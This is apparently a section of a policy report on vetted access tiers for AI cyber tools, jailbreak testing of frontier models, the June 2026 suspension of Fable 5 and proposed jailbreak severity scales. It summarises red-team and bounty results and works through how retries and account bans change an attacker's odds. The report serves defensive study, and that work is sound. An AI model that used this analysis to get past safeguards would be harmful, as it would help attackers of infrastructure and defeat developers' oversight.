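A separate scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic combined the two schemes in October. Members can now use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers.

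| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

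No tier permits physical damage, denial-of-service attacks or extortion, or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

To apply for Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its registration details and declare that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. All applicants must describe their security work.

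Red Team Access requires much more. Organisations must attest to background checks and controls on their devices and network connections. An in-house team must also provide evidence of its skills and of the organisation's security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without an established accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, has two certified testers and can document a recent job.

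To get Specialized Access, an organisation has to show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids and explain why Red Team Access isn't enough. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

A small water utility could probably get Defense Access, which Anthropic considers suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. The utility could use it to analyse an intrusion or check whether a reported flaw affects its equipment. Defense Access would not cover a simulated attack on the controllers, and running a waterworks does not by itself qualify the utility for the highest tier. The utility would more likely hire a testing firm, which would need its own membership and a separate approval to work for clients. Even with Red Team Access, the firm might still have part of the job blocked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified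 defenders* (2026) reports that tests of high-risk safety systems remain subject to real-time blocks in that tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Without trusted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). That is effectively the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

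So an impostor with Defense Access would still struggle to carry out a whole operation, at least if ten challenges are a fair guide. Classifiers would have offered no protection on these tasks against an impostor with a Red Team account, so protection would have to come from vetting, monitoring and the applicant's own security. Members' accounts are therefore worth stealing, which is partly why Anthropic has login requirements. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

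An ID check establishes who someone is but gives little indication of what they will do, and a genuine employee may turn against an employer. Membership of the programme also doesn't prove that a tester has permission to attack a particular plant. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with no retention, which leaves little or nothing to review later.

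OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team. Members still may not deploy malware, steal data or carry out unauthorised testing.

Another option is to restrict what people can do with the model instead of vetting them. Pogorelec notes that Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Customers get some of the stronger model's benefits without an unrestricted chat window. For utilities with little security expertise, help from experts may matter more than either kind of access. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that gives defenders of operational technology on-site engineers, threat research and models.

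## How hard are the safeguards to break?

Few attackers will have a vetted account, so most have to get past the safeguards on a public model. Skilled testers have done this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes within hours. How much this matters depends on what an attacker could then get the model to do.

### Three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or slightly past it into ambiguous work. Suppose someone gets Fable to check which of a water utility's devices are visible from the internet. If the classifiers should have blocked the request, this is a jailbreak, but other tools can run the same check.

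A narrow harmful jailbreak gets an attacker one specific kind of dangerous help. It might produce ransomware but fail on a request to sabotage a dosing pump. Anthropic typically rates these jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they let an attacker do so little. That rating could understate the danger if the model supplies the one thing the attacker lacks. The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant, for example, had already broken in and seem to have failed at the engineering.

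A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. It is the most worrying kind because an attacker who finds one can reuse it for each new task or share it.

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It considered all the jailbreaks reported by then to be minor, including the one from Amazon's researchers. That seems generous, given what British government testers had told the company before the launch.

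### What the British government's testers found

In spring 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version held because the one it received had a configuration problem.

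AISI also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic published the interim findings in June. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out and thought it might eventually succeed.

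AISI warned against comparisons such as calling Fable 5 several times harder to break than GPT-5.5, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Still, the jailbreak on GPT-5.5 worked for everything the testers tried, while the one on Fable 5 worked for questions but only some of the time for longer work.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, so it can reasonably say this one fell short. The distinction matters for ordinary hacking, since an agent that completes a task saves the attacker much more work than one that answers a question. It may matter less for an attack on a plant, because someone trying to understand a stolen engineering manual mostly needs answers.

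The best safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. These requests were not necessarily about cyberattacks. Safeguards also varied a lot between models, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

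The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also become a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an attacker may need mainly computing time to break a safeguard that would take a human expert many hours.

### Bounties, contractors and automated attacks

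For its own tests of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if testers failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards, instead of Fable 5 itself.

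| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for specific tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One browser exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
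| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

The public bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, is by far the largest test, but its 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours averaged 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick variations. Participants could not heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but a real attacker might do both. The two successes were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform, and each method was specific to its task.

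Trajectory Labs got further with far fewer attempts. Its testers used Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite the launch version of the safeguards, which counts as a narrow harmful jailbreak. They had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. They also tried AISI's automated method, which produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agent tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

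Anthropic also had an AI system attack the models. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, had up to 400 turns per task and could go back after being blocked. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, it succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

The tasks were mostly simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. Simple tasks may get past the safeguards more easily because they look more like ordinary work, in which case the 5.4% success rate overstates how often a serious attack would succeed. But the attacker was an older model than its target, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

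Anthropic reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. In one of its capability tests, however, Fable 5 had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working exploits, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A block that late still usually prevents a finished exploit, but the model has already done some of the work.

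People outside Anthropic got broadly similar results. According to Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried Fable 5 on authorised, multi-step exploitation work in launch week, and the system handed every turn to Opus 4.8. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Three AI judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted as they went.

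Thirty publicly known jailbreaks all failed against Fable 5 on single requests. That result doesn't support the claim Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger made to Information Age, that such safeguards fail against even the laziest adversary. Etay Maor of Cato Networks seems closer to the evidence. Maor called the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" in comments to SC Media, and expects them to slow attackers down but not stop those with the time and money to keep testing.

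### Fable 5.1 and later models

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a new round of tests for Fable 5.1. It had added seven tasks to the automated test, removed two that no longer worked, and run the test eight times on each model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved finding and fixing a flaw, which its policy allows, and that six others had produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers did end up with an exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, though the exploit would presumably be just as useful to an attacker whichever model wrote it.

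Other testers got less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. It also tried 24 scenarios involving known software flaws but produced no working exploit.

Anthropic concluded that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is weaker than its statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. To count as critical, a jailbreak also has to be easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could produce might not qualify. Trajectory Labs did not find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

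Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. AISI's September study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined attacks that the model carries out without permission, which is a separate problem from jailbreaks. AISI's posts through late October include no jailbreak test of Astra or Google's Gemini 4.

### Industrial control requests

None of these tests has a separate result for industrial control systems. The categories in Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5.1 are ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploiting known flaws, controlling hacked machines remotely, and self-replication. Anthropic's separate test of harmful examples covers the prohibited and high-risk classes, which include requests for help attacking these systems, but it publishes only the combined score.

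The safeguards could be stronger or weaker for industrial requests than for other requests. A classifier can probably recognise a security assessment of industrial controllers by its topic, but it may miss a harmful change to a control program if the change looks like routine engineering. Developers may also have fewer realistic industrial examples for training the safeguards. A universal jailbreak would probably unblock industrial requests along with everything else, which would make these differences irrelevant.

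### Why developers don't expect a perfect safeguard

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which every program has, but says software flaws are generally easier to find and fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty line, but a classifier learns from examples, so there is no single line to correct when it misjudges a request. Its developer can add the new jailbreak to the training examples, but can't be sure the classifier will recognise the next variation.

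No one can test every input, because a request can take any form that language allows and may run to hundreds of turns with files and program output mixed in. A wider safety margin would help, but only a model that refused every request would be certain never to give a harmful answer.

Anthropic says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It also wants its own testers and partners to find serious jailbreaks first. On this view, a safeguard is useful if it makes an attack slow and expensive enough that the other layers of defense have time to work.

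### A hundred tries, or seven steps

Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of working, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, if each of *n* attempts has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing against a patient attacker who tries 100 times. If the safeguard were ten times better, so that only one attempt in 1,000 worked, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries would fall to about 10%. Over 1,000 tries, it would return to 63%.

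None of the 2,000 submissions in Fable 5's private bounty succeeded. If they had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone making 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. The real rate may be far lower, but 2,000 failures are not enough to show that.

Account bans make the safeguards harder to break by limiting how many times an attacker can try. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% with 100 tries to about 5% with five. To make 100 tries, the attacker would need up to 20 accounts, which are easy to get if each requires only an email address and much harder if each requires a government ID.

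Attempts may also depend on each other in other ways. A classifier that blocks a request once will probably block it again, so sending the same request 100 times may be no better than sending it once. But a skilled attacker learns from each block, which makes later attempts more likely to work. The 5.4% from Anthropic's automated test also can't be used in the formula as the chance that a single try succeeds, because the attacker had up to 400 turns at each task.

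The second calculation favours the defender. Suppose an attack on a waterworks needs a model's help with seven steps, from reading the plant's documents to writing code for a controller, and each request has an even chance of getting past the safeguards. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance that all seven succeed is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, so the safeguards would stop more than 99% of such attacks.

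A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps no longer succeed or fail separately. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding one, the chance of getting help with all seven steps is also 50%, which is 64 times as high as when the steps are independent. In its proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic notes, without giving numbers, that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step an attack requires.

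Retries weaken the protection as well. With three tries at each step, the attacker completes all seven steps about 39% of the time, and with five tries about 80%. If the attacker can retry freely but loses the account at the fifth block, the figure is about 27%. These percentages come from invented starting values, and nobody knows the true ones for an attack on a plant. The example still shows how bans and classifiers support each other. The classifier blocks half of all requests, and the ban limits how many blocks the attacker can get before losing the account.

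An attacker may not need the model for every step. A team that can already break in, and needs help only to understand the pumps and rewrite the control program, has to get two requests past the safeguards instead of seven. If each request independently had an even chance of getting through, both would get through a quarter of the time.

### The hold on new releases

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it did so because its safeguards are not yet strong enough to prevent potential misuse. The pause is to last until the misuse filters improve. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. Scripps News reports that Anthropic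 is using those six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public only three weeks earlier. The two decisions are consistent if the next models are more capable. A jailbreak that takes an expert five days may be tolerable if it produces a browser exploit that other tools could also produce, but intolerable if it enables something only the new model can do. Keeping risk at the same level would then require safeguards to improve at least as fast as the models.

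Amodei described the delays as costly, and they affect only Anthropic's models. SC Media reported that in early June the company predicted other developers could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, a period that began in December.

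## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides what follows?

In June 2026 the US government learned of a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and restricted the model, which then went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. There was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted a scale, and an industry group has since published a similar one.

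### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials, and was worried about frontier models in general rather than just Anthropic's.

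On Friday 12 June, the Department of Commerce placed export controls on both models, effective immediately. The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

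Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with officials on the new classifier for Fable. Anthropic says that in the fewer than 1% of cases where the reported technique still gets past the classifier, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

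The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This was a considerable change in who decided, because Anthropic had released the model three weeks earlier on its own judgement.

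### Was the jailbreak serious?

Officials cited national security but gave few public details. They reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could return to general release.

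Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about the models' capabilities as well as this one technique, or if they used the quickest legal tool they had. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier AI. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after public clashes over AI regulation, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it gives no evidence that this dispute led to the order.

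In its first statement, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It objected that such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

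After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said it had tested weaker models and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named in its test of the exploit code could also reproduce that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

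This is good evidence that the output Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else a more determined attacker might have obtained from Fable with the same technique. A flaw is also easier to find when the tester already knows it is there, and Anthropic did not report how many attempts the weaker models needed. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government restricted the model even though its own experts rated the safeguards highly.

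Outside opinion mostly leaned towards Anthropic. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor at most and the US response out of proportion, but admitted to very limited knowledge of the specifics. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, is more sympathetic to the government's worry that a jailbroken frontier model could put offensive tools in the wrong hands, but also gives weight to the tests on weaker models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that even narrow jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk fields. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

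### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The five CJS levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

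The level depends on scores for four things.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
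| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if the model mixes good and useless output that only an expert could sort, since the attacker still needs an expert. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate might still produce something that even a veteran hacker would want.

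A grader looks at capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The final rating can be higher than that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but it can't be lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

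In one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). At the other end of the scale, a model that reproduces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026).

On this scale, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound. A government that accepted the scale would have had little reason to act on the jailbreak alone.

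### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into systems all over the world through a flaw the owners did not know about.

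If the technique found only this one flaw, its breadth score would be zero, which would keep the total lower. But Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise a rating, so the final level could still be high.

If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell. This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a score, which presumably stops graders from marking down the result of one assessment. A later assessment starts again with the tools available at that time.

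A jailbreak can score zero while the flaw itself remains dangerous, because the rating covers only what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. An attacker who can use a scanner doesn't need the jailbreak. Industrial equipment can go unfixed for years, and a plant still running the faulty component would be as exposed as ever.

### A jailbreak that yields a textbook

A jailbreak that got Fable to explain how a controller adjusts a dosing pump would be CJS-0. Anyone can read the same explanation in NIST's free guide, so the capability gain is zero. The rating would be the same even if someone had posted the technique online and it worked at the first attempt for any basic question about control systems, although it would then score at or near the top for discoverability and ease of weaponisation.

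Since textbook material is in Anthropic's benign class, all the jailbreak has done is undo a false positive.

The jailbreak is harder to rate if the same technique also works when the user attaches a utility's stolen engineering files and asks what they mean. No textbook covers that particular plant, but another AI model might explain the files as well as Fable does, in which case the gain is still zero. If Fable explains them slightly better, the gain might be one point, and the scores for the other axes then count too. For a jailbreak that is already public and easy to use, a small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the rating by more than one level.

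Capability gain is also hard to judge for cyber-physical attacks because Anthropic defines it by what would help a cyber expert. Someone who can break into any network may know nothing about water chemistry. A basic explanation of a water treatment plant could help that person more than another exploit would, but a grader thinking only about hacking skill might miss this. Experiments that compare people working with and without a model measure the gain better, but they take much longer than a developer can wait before responding to a jailbreak.

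### A baseline that moves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It has the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from zero to three. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

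The Forum also measures capability gain against whatever else is available. Getting a model to flood a website with traffic, for example, adds little because criminals already sell that service. As other models improve, a jailbreak's rating will tend to fall, even if the developer of the jailbroken model fixes nothing.

This makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first. Blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and inconveniences defenders, who often want the same help. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a particular software flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too so that someone can fix it.

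The argument that a jailbreak matters little when attackers have alternatives is weaker for a government. Suppose five companies sell models that can all find the same kind of flaw, and all five have filters that are easy to get past. Each company can rate the severity of a jailbreak of its own model at zero because attackers could use the other four. But if all five improved their filters, attackers would lose this help in finding flaws, unless they could get it from an open-weight model or some other tool. A regulator might be able to get all five to improve their filters, which no single company can do.

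If graders include poorly protected models in the comparison, one developer's weak safeguards can also lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in every other developer's models. GPT-5.5 was one of the models Anthropic used to show that Fable's output was not unusual, and British government testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that spring.

The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security practices. That is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide how urgently to act.

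### Developers grade their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation has better contacts with the companies than most, but the two write that developers still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

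Many researchers have less access than that. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that its model had given steps for building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can keep them from ever discussing what they found.

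Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for findings submitted this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel because of government pressure over Fable, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous than others.

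A public scale should help with the grading itself, because outsiders can apply the same criteria and object if the company's grade looks wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft scale. The rule against lowering a score also removes one way to play down a bad result.

However, the rule doesn't control the scores that go into the calculation. Whoever grades a jailbreak decides which existing tools to compare it with and how hard to test them, and a finding of zero gain ends the matter. For example, when Trajectory Labs reported possible breaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided how much each one mattered. Its reasons may well have been right, but a company that sells the model is poorly placed to make the final decision.

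Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to report each such case in published statistics. In the longer run, they propose a third-party clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and set a deadline for fixing the problem before publication. Software security has had a roughly similar body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

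Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about who owns the scale, and suggests moving it to an independent group such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer helped found that scoring project and admits to being biased. The Frontier Model Forum has taken over the scale from a single company, but the forum's members are still the companies whose models would be graded.

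Letting the government decide also has problems. In June officials acted quickly and, by Anthropic's account, without written evidence or any published standard. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have had to explain which part of the assessment they disputed.

### Where physical harm comes in

Neither scale has an axis for what happens to people or machinery if an attack succeeds. Two jailbreaks could be equally broad, easy to use and hard to discover, but one helps an expert deface websites while the other helps an expert change the chemical dosing at a waterworks. Anthropic's top score for capability gain does require severe consequences, so a grader could use it to distinguish the two. Below that level, the difference affects the rating mainly if someone uses the power to raise it.

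Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a rating is open-ended, so a grader could include a threat to a town's water. It is less clear whether the grader could raise the rating when the capability gain is zero, because the draft ends the scoring at that point but also allows a final rating above the calculated one. Anthropic's plans for responding to jailbreaks do mention infrastructure. If attackers were using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to a power grid, for instance, the company would begin emergency measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, when the harm would already be under way.

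The content-based framework of Linder and colleagues handles this better because it rates the risk of harm separately. A jailbreak scale could do the same, but this would add another judgement to argue over, since cyberattacks have so rarely caused large physical harm that graders would have few real cases to compare with.

Resilient Cyber makes a related criticism, that a jailbreak's danger depends on where the model is used. The same technique is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious threat in an agent that can operate production systems. CVSS had the same weakness for years, because it rated flaws without considering whether anyone was exploiting them or whether the affected machine was exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on it. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft also thinks severity should depend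 on the consequences as well as the technique.

A developer usually can't see what a customer has connected to its model, so it may have to rate the jailbreak in general terms. A plant's owner then has to work out what the rating means for its own pumps. As Resilient Cyber points out, most organisations never worked out what CVSS scores meant for their own systems, and small water utilities seem especially unlikely to do so with jailbreak ratings.

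### What official rules require

Official rules mostly cover how a developer manages risk overall, and they barely cover individual jailbreaks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, provides for a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to let officials test the fixes. These are the company's own commitments. It hopes an industry standard will follow, which it describes as voluntary.

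California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model conducts it without meaningful human oversight and it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. A model that only explains a plant's controllers to a human attacker would fall outside this definition, and a jailbreak that has caused no harm would not normally be a reportable incident.

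The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names cyber offence as a risk that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, and it specifically mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework based mainly on the code. Under this framework, a developer identifies its risks, analyses them and sets out which it will accept.

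METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had already published policies of this sort. The companies it studied use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, to decide when a model needs closer evaluation, but each company writes its own policy.

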